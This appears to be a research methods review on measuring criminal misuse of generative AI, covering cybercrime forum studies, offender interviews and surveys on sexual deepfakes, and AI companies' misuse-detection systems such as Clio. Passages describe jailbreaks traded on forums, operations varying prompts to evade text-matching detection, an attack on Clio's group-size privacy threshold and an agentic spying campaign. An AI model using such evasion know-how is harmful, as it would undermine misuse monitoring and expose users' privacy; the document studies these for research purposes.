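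The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and no market for AI services that run botnets or set up servers. These absences are among the study's most important findings. The researchers argue that when something works, forum members usually start selling it, or at least selling lessons in it. This argument is good for methods with many potential customers, but weaker for methods that stop working once defenders hear of them. An absence is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. If 300 random threads contain no example of something, it could still occur in about 1% of the collection, or nearly 1,000 threads. Finding none in 20,000 random threads would lower that limit to about 15, but unfortunately the study is vague about how the researcher chose the extra reading.

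### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the study to 10 July 2026. The new collection had 175,290 threads and 142 topics, and they read 575 threads.

The biggest change was that large numbers of people on the forums began using Claude for coding from January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They used it mostly for the ordinary programming that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and complaints that AI-written projects had become unmanageable grew much more common. Posters typically announced a finished program and then asked why it wasn't selling.

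Jailbreaks had become more elaborate. Members were also trading "skills", which are packaged instructions for AI tools, and asking how to remove the watermarks that AI companies put on images. Some people sold fake access to Claude. Members discussed AI agents somewhat, mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots, but they talked a lot more about racks of mobile phones that make bots look like separate people.

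The researchers still found no major disruption of hacking, but their later data no longer support the summary that cybercriminals have hardly adopted AI. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's press release about the earlier findings, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, is therefore out of date.

The extension needs more caution than the original. The 175,290 threads go back to November 2022, like the first collection, so the increase of nearly 80% may partly reflect older threads that the archive added later. The language model also selected 548 of the 575 threads that the researchers read. They drew another 100 threads by keyword and 100 by stratified sampling, but most of these must have duplicated the model's picks, because only 27 of the 575 came from elsewhere. Selection by the model had exaggerated vibe coding the first time. The change was probably real, since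 forum members' complaints fit it, but the new sample can't show how large it was.

### A smaller study with vetted forums

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors about 170 cybercrime forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They asked the company's AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. After reviewing AI-written summaries of these, they kept 163 threads from 21 forums and coded them by hand.

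Dupont and colleagues excluded threads about sexual images, threads about using AI to trade cryptocurrency, and long lists of free AI tools. They don't say how many threads each exclusion removed. The exclusions were reasonable for a study of how hackers take up a new technology, but image abuse and dubious money-making schemes are a large part of what Hughes and colleagues found, so the two studies together can't show which uses are most common.

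The researchers took their main codes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided the adoption of an innovation into five stages: hearing about it, forming an opinion, deciding, putting it to use, and confirming or reversing the decision. They concluded that AI was still at the stage of experiment and curiosity in early 2025, with a small core of people seriously adapting it. Those people had got further with scams than with malware. Forum members named 27 criminal AI products, but only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Some worried that the products included a way for the sellers to steal from their customers.

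This study is a useful check on the Cambridge one because it covers vetted forums. Dupont and colleagues rated 31.9% of the discussions as technically advanced, yet the doubts about AI were much the same. They can't tell how much the company's search tool missed. They cite an earlier evaluation that gave the company's system an accuracy of about 96%, but because nearly every thread is irrelevant, a search can miss most of the relevant ones and still score well on accuracy.

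### Counting mentions on Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues counted AI terms, whereas the other two teams mostly read the discussions. They started from the main fraud community on Dread, found the 20 communities that its members mentioned most, and removed general discussion hubs, marketplace channels and communities with little activity. The remaining nine contained 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from building technical tools to cashing out, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

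The researchers found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, or 0.30% of the total. The hacking community produced 682 of them. The banking community, which the researchers used to represent carrying out a fraud, produced three, and the money-laundering community produced five. Neither had mentioned AI before ChatGPT, and the money-laundering community first did so in February 2025.

Those two communities are small, so low counts were likely anyway. If their members had mentioned AI as often as everyone outside the hacking community did, there would have been about nine mentions in the first and 15 in the second. The shortfall is probably real, but it is based on eight messages. The counts also measure where people talk about AI, which may differ from where they use it. For example, someone who asks the launderers how to move $5,000 has no reason to mention that ChatGPT wrote the messages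 that brought in the money. Sundriyal and colleagues also labelled whole communities, so a post in the hacking community about using a chatbot on a victim counts as building tools.

The abstract describes AI as saturating the communities where people share knowledge. That is a strong word, given that about 1% of messages in the hacking community mentioned AI and below 0.2% did in the others. The researchers are more careful later, when they say they can't tell whether communities further down the chain rarely mention AI because of limits on what it can do, a delay, or people's reluctance to talk.

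| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues | Sundriyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | CrimeBB forums, open to anyone | 21 forums, some vetted | Nine communities on Dread |
| When | November 2022 to July 2026 | January to July 2025 | February 2018 to January 2026 |
| How they found AI talk | 13 terms, then sampling | A company's AI search, then selection by hand | 32 expressions |
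| Threads or messages | 3,203 threads read, later 575 | 163 threads read | 1,102 messages counted |
| Main result | AI helps with volume schemes and ordinary coding | Mostly experiment and doubt | Talk concentrated among hackers |

The studies aren't fully independent, because 26 of the 163 threads in the middle column also came from Dread.

### Telling use from talk

Most posts about AI aren't evidence that anyone committed a crime with it. *AI in the underground*, a review of forum posts from 2026 by the security company Sophos, gives several examples of advertising. One seller offered an updated version of Cobalt Strike, a long-established intrusion tool, with a connection to Claude. Sophos judged that the AI label mainly helped the product stand out, because the new features added convenience but no new way of attacking. Other accounts quickly endorsed sellers who had just joined, and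 a reader can't tell whether the endorsers were customers, friends or the sellers themselves under other names.

Boasts on forums are often predictions rather than reports of success. Hughes and colleagues quote a tutorial on using DeepSeek to disguise malware, complete with the prompt. The poster says the result "should" get past Windows Defender, but doesn't say that it did. The replies are also worth reading. In reply to this tutorial, a more experienced member joked that malware like this would make a security analyst's job very easy.

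Posts that express curiosity are the easiest to recognise. People ask where to download DarkGPT, or discuss a news story about a cloned voice. A hundred posts about one news story show only that forum members have read about it.

The best evidence that forum members have used a tool is mundane, specific detail. One member, for example, had tried ten scripts for collecting email from a server before ChatGPT wrote one that worked. Complaints are even better evidence because few people have any reason to invent them, and someone who complains about reaching a usage limit has almost certainly used the product. But such posts don't always show what the person used it for. The email script could have been for work, and Hughes and colleagues found that most success stories about coding came from legal projects.

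A coder should record separately what a poster claims, what he shows, what he stands to gain and whether the task was criminal. The coder would record Tomas's boast about making $40,000 as an unsupported claim. If Tomas came back a week later to complain that the chatbot's Spanish sounded like a bank letter, the coder would count that as use, and as criminal use if the thread was about winning over a widow.

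Changes in how much people discuss a topic are harder to interpret. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues, who had read the threads, think the decline more likely came from the methods starting to work, which left less to ask, than from people giving up.

Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security companies keep undercover accounts on these forums and have to post regularly to stay credible, so an unknown share of the talk about criminal AI comes from investigators. Members also use chatbots to write posts that build up their reputation.

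### People who never post

A small minority of users writes much of what researchers read. On the forum Dread, 8.8% of accounts produced 48.4% of the content. Archives of posts also don't include people who only read.

Some people who misuse generative AI don't discuss it on underground forums. Someone with a profitable method gains nothing by teaching it to competitors, as one forum member told people hoping to get rich from AI-generated influencers. Organised crime groups and state hackers can ask their colleagues for advice. Workers held by force in scam compounds may never have heard of the forums. A man who uses an app to nudify a picture of a colleague needs no advice, so forum studies can miss one of the most common kinds of offender. This is one reason forum studies can find little cause for alarm while AI companies, which see accounts belonging to all these kinds of people, publish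 alarming reports.

Researchers can reach some of the missing people by collecting from other places. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre noticed activity declining on the forums it collects and people moving to chat services, and it now also holds 14 million messages from 1,521 cybercrime channels on Telegram and Discord. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil spent five years copying a closed Russian- and English-language hacking forum, slowly enough that its administrators wouldn't notice and ban their accounts. They collected about 1.3 million posts, ending in August 2025, a few months before the rush to Claude that the Cambridge team saw on the open forums.

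## Interviewing and surveying people who misuse AI

Interviews and surveys may reach people who have little reason to post on a crime forum, such as a man who has used AI to make a fake nude from a photograph of a colleague. Interviews are better for learning how and why people offend. Surveys can estimate how many people offend, if researchers have some idea of how many respondents give false answers.

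### Finding people to interview

Many researchers start with a panel, a list of people who have agreed to receive questionnaires and invitations from a market research company, usually for a small reward. Panels reach offenders the police don't know about, including those who regard what they did as a joke. They miss people who never sign up and people who won't admit an offence to a company that has their payment details. Tomas, the invented romance fraudster, could join a panel, but he would have to admit to fraud for a reward much smaller than what one victim sends him.

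Snowball referral means asking participants to introduce the researcher to people they know. In *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) combined it with direct contact online. They interviewed 28 people who use AI to make sexual content of any kind, recruiting them through their own contacts, referrals and the moderators of large online communities. Each participant received $40, plus $10 for every person they referred who completed an interview. A friend's recommendation can persuade someone who would ignore a stranger. But friends often use the same tools and make the same excuses, and referrals miss people who have nobody to refer them. Most of the 28 participants came from a single community.

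Researchers who approach people through moderators also miss private groups and anyone who uses a nudify app without joining a community. Mink and colleagues weren't looking for offenders and contacted only communities whose rules banned non-consensual images, but three of the 28 interviewees disclosed that they had made such images. None of the three had mentioned it in the screening survey, and one took back the admission once the interviewer began asking about norms and boundaries. The retraction is a good reason to ask people what they did before asking what they think is acceptable. Some of the other 25 may also have made such images without saying so.

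Researchers can find people in prisons whose offences a court has established, and can compare their answers with their case files. But prisons hold only offenders who were caught and received a custodial sentence. None of the ten perpetrators in the Australian interviews by Flynn and colleagues had faced a legal penalty, so recruiting in prisons would have missed all of them. Prisoners may also shape their answers with parole or an appeal in mind. Because investigations and trials are slow, many prisoners will describe AI tools that are a few years old.

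Treatment programmes include people sent by a court and people who sought help themselves. Participants are used to discussing what they did, so they give fuller interviews, but they may repeat explanations they learned in the programme. They have also accepted, at least officially, that they have a problem, unlike the many offenders who think they did nothing wrong. Recruiting from these programmes is of little use for studying fraud or propaganda, since they mostly deal with sexual offending, violence and addiction.

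### Ten people who made sexual deepfakes

Flynn and colleagues used a recruitment company to invite participants. Of the people invited, 33 reported that they qualified, and 25 gave interviews in June 2024. Ten were perpetrators (eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53), and the rest were victims. Where possible, a male interviewer who had worked in programmes for perpetrators spoke to the men. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

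The interviewers asked perpetrators what they had done, where they got the original pictures, which tools they used, why they did it and whether they thought at the time that it was harmful. The lead author then coded the transcripts. Some codes came from the interviews, and others came from existing theories about how men encourage one another's abuse of women and how offenders excuse their actions. Using these theories makes the results easier to compare with earlier research, but it also makes the analyst more likely to find what the theories predict.

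The perpetrators described three motives: curiosity, approval from friends and a wish to cause harm. One got a "little God like buzz" from seeing what he could create. Another made images of male friends having sex with men, as a joke for their bachelor parties, and had some printed on T-shirts. A third wanted revenge on an ex-partner who had cheated on him, so he set up fake dating profiles in the man's name and showed faked nudes to anyone who got in touch. Motives often overlapped, and curiosity was rarely the only one. A fourth motive, money, came up only in interviews with victims, four of whom described threats to share fake images unless they paid.

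Most of the perpetrators recognized that deepfakes might hurt people, but they excused their own. They said it was only a joke, the tools made it easy, or the victim deserved it. One belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures from a woman's account on OnlyFans, a subscription site. A couple of members objected, but the rest decided it was acceptable because she had put the pictures online herself.

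Ten volunteers are enough to establish that a motive exists and to show how it works. For example, the interviews show that some men make these images to show their friends, so a campaign that warns only about sexual predators would probably miss them. But ten people can't show what share of offenders have each motive, or that a motive nobody mentioned is rare. If one in eight offenders did it for money, a random sample of ten would include none of them about a quarter of the time. These ten weren't a random sample, either, and blackmailers may be less likely to volunteer than pranksters because they have more to fear from an interview.

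Two other gaps are suspicious. All ten perpetrators had shared the images they made, so the study has nothing from people who keep them to themselves. Flynn and colleagues also don't report sexual gratification as a motive, which is odd for sexual images. It was among the motives of the three offenders in Mink and colleagues' study, along with boredom, status in a community and payment. People may be less willing to tell an interviewer about arousal than about a prank.

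The perpetrators in Australia also expressed little guilt. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) studied 134 Reddit posts about specific cases and sorted the perpetrators' posts into those about regret and guilt and those about excitement and addiction. Reddit users write anonymously, which may make them more honest, but someone who feels no guilt has less reason to write a confession. Neither study can show how common remorse is.

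Publicity can make broader claims from a small sample than the paper does. Monash University's press release *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* quotes the lead author as saying that "some young men" treat making these images as normal. That may be true, but the ten perpetrators in the study had an average age of 36.9, and curiosity was especially common among those over 35, who had grown up without such tools.

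### Insiders from scam compounds

A research panel won't reach people held in a guarded compound in Myanmar, so Gressel and colleagues found insiders from romance scams through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally well enough to take part. Of the 145 insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

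The interviews ran from 2022 to 2025. For safety, the researchers took detailed notes instead of recording them. Two researchers separately coded some of the same notes and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They therefore interpreted the notes similarly, but nobody can check the notes against a recording.

The findings on AI come from 34 interviews that began in late 2024, when the researchers added questions about it. All 34 people said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they were told to reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. Operations used AI to draft, polish and translate messages, and they routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to convince victims that the scammer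 was who they claimed to be. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described newer practices, such as using AI to vary the opening message, sharing collections of prompts, or having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once.

Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. That reason weakens as access prices fall, so this finding may already be out of date. Insiders also said senior staff took over to get the money once a victim trusted the worker, because they considered this stage too important to automate.

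The 34 accounts are good evidence that using ChatGPT was normal in these operations, but they may not be independent. Workers in one compound follow the same managers' instructions, so ten accounts from it may reveal little more about other compounds than one would. Low-level workers know what they typed but may not know what the software team was building, while the AI specialists who do know have a reason to exaggerate its importance. It helps that the study includes both groups, and that both describe AI as an aid to human scammers.

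According to the paper's abstract, 87% of scam labour consists of conversational tasks that AI could readily take over. But this figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped with the help of floor plans and staffing data, and other compounds may divide the work differently. The study also doesn't cover people like Tomas, who works alone and whom no anti-trafficking charity would refer to a researcher.

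### Why surveys give such different rates

To find out how common sexual deepfake abuse is, researchers have put questions about it to thousands of people at a time. In a survey published in 2026, Rebecca Umbach and four co-authors questioned 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. As Döring and Le (2026) report, 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of someone without consent, and 18.0% had viewed such images. The other surveys got quite different results:

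| Survey | Who answered | What they admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries, published 2026 | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | Creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images without consent | 3.2% |
| Ten countries, published 2024 | More than 16,000 people | Deepfake pornography offences | 1.8% |
| Three countries, published 2022 | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual images altered by any digital means | 7.6% |
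| Spain, published 2026 | 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 | Making fake sexual content of someone close to them | 11.8% |
| Spain, published 2026 | The same people | Spreading such content | 12.6% |

The ten-country figure comes from *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024). The 2022 survey comes from *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2022). People often round the survey's result to 8%.

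The two three-country surveys counted different things, so the lower figure in the 2026 survey is very unlikely to mean that this kind of abuse fell by more than half as AI tools spread. The 2022 survey included images altered with ordinary editing software, and most of its respondents answered before convincing AI image tools were easy to get. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the 2026 survey counted images altered without AI separately. Another 1.4% of its respondents had created, shared or threatened to share such images, 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved, and 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that didn't exist. Adding these to the 3.2% gives at most 5.4%, which removes about half of the gap between the surveys.

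The choice of countries also affects the results. In the 2026 survey, 6.1% of people in the UK admitted the AI offences, against 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Each country supplied about 2,400 respondents, so an unweighted average would be about 4.1%. The researchers presumably weighted the countries by adult population (roughly 265 million in the US, 55 million in the UK and 21 million in Australia), which gives the headline figure of 3.2%. That figure therefore mostly reflects Americans' answers, and the 2022 survey didn't cover the US. It covered New Zealand instead, where people admitted more image-based sexual abuse of all kinds than people in Australia or the UK did.

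The questions also covered different periods of people's lives. The 2026 survey asked how often, since turning 18, respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. The 2022 survey included 16- and 17-year-olds and asked whether respondents had ever done such things, so a picture a respondent made at 15 of a classmate would count.

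Panel surveys also don't get answers from everyone they invite. In *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues used the same 6,109 respondents as the 2022 deepfake paper and report that the company sent 64,241 invitations, a response rate of 9.5%. Offenders who made up 4% of the people invited would make up 7.7% of respondents if they were twice as likely as other people to respond, and about 2% if they were half as likely.

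The Spanish survey has the highest rates and the most loosely worded questions. In *AI altered explicit imagery abuse*, G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido (2026) asked about "creating fake intimate or sexual content of close people" with "AI or similar". Respondents could answer that they had done it, that they had seen someone around them do it, or neither. The questions quoted in the paper don't mention consent, so someone who made a picture with a partner's approval could truthfully say yes. The respondents were also young, and young people admit more of this behaviour in other surveys. On the other hand, the questions left out celebrities and strangers, which would have lowered the rates.

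Within the Spanish sample, though, only 6% of those aged 16 to 19 said they had made such content, compared with 14–15% of the groups in their twenties. News reports about schoolboys nudifying classmates suggest the opposite pattern. The survey doesn't show which age group offends more often, because the older groups have had more years to do it and teenagers may be more afraid to admit it.

Differences like these existed before AI. Powell and colleagues list earlier surveys that found rates of sharing real sexual images from 5.1% to 35.2%. They also cite a pooled analysis of eight such studies, only five of which took consent into account when measuring the behaviour. In a study of British students by Walker and colleagues, 16.4% had shared "sexy pictures" without consent, but only 3.8% had shared videos. Before comparing two rates, a researcher should check whether the questionnaires match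 on the act, the tool, the victim, consent and the period covered.

### What surveys add on motives

The 2026 survey supports some of what the ten Australian perpetrators said. According to Hedrih, people who created deepfakes most often wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, and people who shared them most often did it for fun or as a joke. However, 22% of creators and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy someone's reputation, while 12% of creators and 20% of sharers did it for money. The interviews found no perpetrator who wanted money, which isn't surprising with only ten people. Both studies recruited through companies, so their agreement doesn't show whether offenders who stay off those companies' lists have similar motives.

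The Spanish results on motive are much weaker. One question asked perpetrators why they thought people in general made this kind of content with AI, and the researchers analysed the answers as the perpetrators' own motives. Another set of questions asked for respondents' own reasons, but it went to anyone who had admitted any form of digital sexual violence, so the answers might not be about deepfakes. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido used statistical methods to group the answers into themes such as attention-seeking and carelessness, but grouping the answers doesn't show that they describe the perpetrators' own motives for making deepfakes.

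### When people answer falsely

Some offenders say no, and some innocent people say yes because they misread the question, click carelessly or find it funny. The two errors pull the result in opposite directions:

observed rate = true rate × share who admit it + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

Here, the share who admit it is the proportion of offenders who answer yes, and the false-yes rate is the proportion of everyone else who does. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

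true rate = (observed rate − false-yes rate) ÷ (share who admit it − false-yes rate)

Take the 3.2% from the 2026 survey and suppose that 1% of innocent people say yes. If every offender admits it, the true rate is 0.022 ÷ 0.99, or about 2.2%. If only half do, it is 0.022 ÷ 0.49, or about 4.5%. Other assumptions move it much further:

| False-yes rate | All offenders admit it | Half admit it | A quarter admit it |
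|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 9.2% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.2% |

The 2026 survey's large sample does not narrow this range. Surveying 70,000 people would make the observed rate more precise but leave the same uncertainty about who was telling the truth.

False admissions matter because so few respondents have offended. If 2.2% of people had offended and all of them admitted it, a survey of 1,000 people would include 22 real offenders and about 10 people who said yes by mistake or for fun. Almost a third of the apparent offenders would have done nothing, but their answers about age, motives and victims would still be included in the description of a typical offender.

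A false-yes rate of 1% is plausible. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked members of an online opt-in panel in 2022 whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Bogus answers were especially common among young and Hispanic respondents. The 2026 deepfake survey found higher rates of offending among younger and non-white people, and careless answers could account for some of that difference.

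The 2022 survey contains another pattern that could come from careless answering. Powell and colleagues found that 1,070 people admitted at least one kind of image-based sexual abuse, and 479 of these (45%) admitted all three kinds (taking or creating images, distributing them, and threatening to distribute them). Of the 536 who had made threats, 89% also admitted the other two. People who commit one kind of abuse may well commit the others, but someone who clicked yes to every question would produce the same answers.

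Researchers can estimate the false-yes rate by asking about something nobody could have done, such as using a nudify app that doesn't exist. They can also ask those who admit an offence which tool they used, or repeat the question a few weeks later. Estimating how many offenders stay silent is harder because it requires a group of known offenders who don't realise that the researchers know about their offences. Three people in Mink and colleagues' study disclosed their offences only in an interview, which suggests that a short questionnaire can miss many offenders, but a rate can't be estimated from three people.

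### Randomised response

One way to get more honest answers is to make a yes harmless to the person who gives it. Stanley Warner proposed the method, known as randomised response, in 1965, and there are now several versions of it. A common one works like this:

1. The respondent privately rolls a die and tells nobody the result.
2. Anyone who rolls a one answers yes, whatever the truth is.
3. Anyone who rolls a six answers no, whatever the truth is.
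4. Anyone who rolls a two, three, four or five answers the question truthfully.

A yes no longer proves anything about the person, because it may mean only that they rolled a one. But one-sixth of respondents should say yes for that reason, and four-sixths should tell the truth, so the expected share of yeses is 1/6 + (4/6 × true rate). If 18.8% say yes, the researcher subtracts 16.7%, divides the remaining 2.1% by 4/6, and estimates a true rate of 3.2%.

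Using the die makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that 7,231 people took part. About 1,360 would say yes, but around 1,205 of them only because they had rolled a one. Chance variation in the size of that large group would make the small number of real admissions harder to estimate. With direct questions, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 3.2% would run from about 2.8% to 3.6%, ignoring the effect of weighting. With the die, it would run from about 1.8% to 4.6%. To match the precision of direct questions, the researchers would need roughly 80,000 respondents.

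That loss of precision can still be worthwhile if many offenders would otherwise lie. Suppose the true rate is 6.4% and half of offenders deny it when asked directly. If nobody falsely said yes, a direct survey would give an estimate of 3.2%, with a small margin of error. If using the die led everyone to follow the rules, the same number of respondents would give an estimate of around 6.4%, plus or minus 1.4 points.

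The method gives badly wrong estimates if people don't follow the rules. An innocent person who rolls a one has to say they have made sexual images of somebody without consent, and some will refuse. If one respondent in ten says no regardless of the roll, the survey will estimate a true rate of 3.2% as about 0.4%. People answering online may also doubt that the die is private, particularly if it is an animation on the survey company's website. Letting them use a real die, or a friend's birthday, removes that worry. Researchers can also give two random groups different odds of being told to say yes, then compare the results to estimate how many people said no whatever they rolled.

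## Analysing AI companies' usage logs, and getting access to them

Surveys depend on what people will admit, whereas an AI company's usage logs record what they typed. But nearly all the use these logs record is innocent, and the company decides who can read them.

### From a log to a finding

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators find misuse of Claude, work out who is behind it where they can, and ban the accounts. A company that also wants statistics has to turn each case into something it can count, so the whole process has about six steps:

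1. Software flags suspicious activity. Classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise things like requests for malware, score the conversations. Tips from security companies and other outsiders bring in more accounts.
2. An investigator reads the flagged activity and decides whether it broke the company's rules.
3. The investigator looks for other accounts with the same owner. Shared payment details, network addresses or oddly worded prompts can give them away.
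4. A person or a language model writes a summary of what each account did.
5. A coder, again human or machine, matches the actions in the summary to categories from a fixed list.
6. An analyst counts the categories across all the accounts.

Human investigators are necessary because most flags are false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve someone preparing a crime. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand will produce about 1,090 flags, and 92% of these will be wrong.

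An investigator who misses a link between accounts will count one offender as several. A coder who works from summaries can't count anything the summaries leave out. For example, if a summary mentions a password-stealing program but not whether it worked, the coder can't count it as working or broken.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

Classifiers find only what somebody has trained them to find. To look for misuse that nobody had anticipated, Anthropic built a system that groups similar conversations and describes each group. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

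1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. As in topic modelling, another model turns each answer into a list of numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the lists into groups.
4. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
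6. A further model checks the descriptions and removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.
7. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

K-means puts every conversation into a group, unlike the program that Hughes and colleagues used on forum threads, which left some threads without a topic. An unusual crime can therefore end up in the nearest ordinary group. Messages from Tomas, the invented romance fraudster, would probably end up in the same group as those of thousands of people who want help with their Spanish.

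In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations about ordinary subjects, but the artificial users weren't trying to hide anything. Clio is also cheap, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

The statistics that Anthropic publishes from Clio can fairly be called "privacy-preserving", but the company weakens the privacy protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, because Anthropic has to identify accounts to ban them.

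Clio is best at finding misuse that involves many accounts. In one case, a large group of accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed an automated spam operation. Another group used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Some of these operations varied their prompts enough to get past software that looks for matching text.

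Companies can also use Clio to test their other safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged that group. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounted for about half of the variation between groups in the other. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of one group of conversations about "unconstrained" role-play. Because the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, this check would miss any mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made.

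Clio only detects patterns across many conversations, so it won't find one person doing something terrible. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that Clio can't prove a kind of misuse is absent. Their published results cover only individual customers of Claude's website, although safety investigators also run Clio on some traffic from customers' own software.

Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. The main evidence for it in *Clio* is an audit of 5,000 conversations, in which no private information remained at the end of the process. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from such a system. One possible weak point is the minimum group size. Clio discards groups that are too small, but an attacker who opened enough accounts could add conversations to the group containing a victim's conversation until it was large enough to keep.

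At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, developed a version with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. It limits how much one record can affect what the system publishes. For any possible set of results:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

ε is the privacy limit and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε set to 1, and ignoring δ, including someone's record can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. To do this, Urania adds randomness when it groups conversations and builds its descriptions from keywords that enough conversations share.

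If each record is one conversation, the protection is weaker for someone with hundreds of conversations. The guarantee also makes the method unsuitable for finding rare offenders, because results that barely depend on any one person can't reveal what one person did. A company that wants to both publish trends and catch criminals will probably need a separate system for each.

### The 832 banned accounts

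*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's largest published count of misuse. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. They don't say how many other accounts Anthropic banned for such activity, so readers can't tell whether the 832 are most of the total or a small fraction.

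The researchers classified the activity using ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods seen in real cyberattacks that MITRE, an American non-profit, runs. ATT&CK has 14 "tactics", which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Each tactic contains numbered "techniques" for achieving it. For example, attackers in one spying operation had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search a database for powerful user accounts. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* codes this as T1087, Account Discovery.

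Guru and colleagues extracted 13,873 observations from summaries of the accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. That averages almost 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation seems to mean that an account used a technique, regardless of how often. If so, someone who asked for malware once counts the same as someone who asked every day.

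Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks or hide them:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any method of avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

The last row, which covers what security specialists call lateral movement, represents 54 accounts. Its low share may mean hackers seldom want AI's help once they are inside a network. But they could also have switched by then to another model, or to older tools that already worked. Researchers can't tell from the logs which explanation is right.

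The spying operation used 30 techniques, no more than some accounts that the researchers rated low-risk. It was unusual because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of the attack by itself, and the ATT&CK catalogue has no technique number for that.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

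| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear bad intent, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, and signals from threat intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface was |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. Somebody who has built working malware but hasn't yet attacked anyone might get 30, 30 and 0. Multiplying those scores gives zero, while adding them gives 60, which brings the account to an investigator's attention. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the total doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It measures how worried Anthropic should be rather than uplift, so an expert who barely needs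 the chatbot could still score highly.

The main result is that the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The spying operation, the most dangerous Anthropic had seen, scored 100. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

### Which results could come from the scoring

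The high scores for lateral movement may partly result from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues list it among the activities with "the highest per-actor risk weight". If the formula gives extra points for lateral movement, accounts used for it will score higher even if they were otherwise no more dangerous. If the phrase only means that those accounts had high average scores, the problem is smaller, but investigators would still tend to give more impact points to someone already inside a victim's network.

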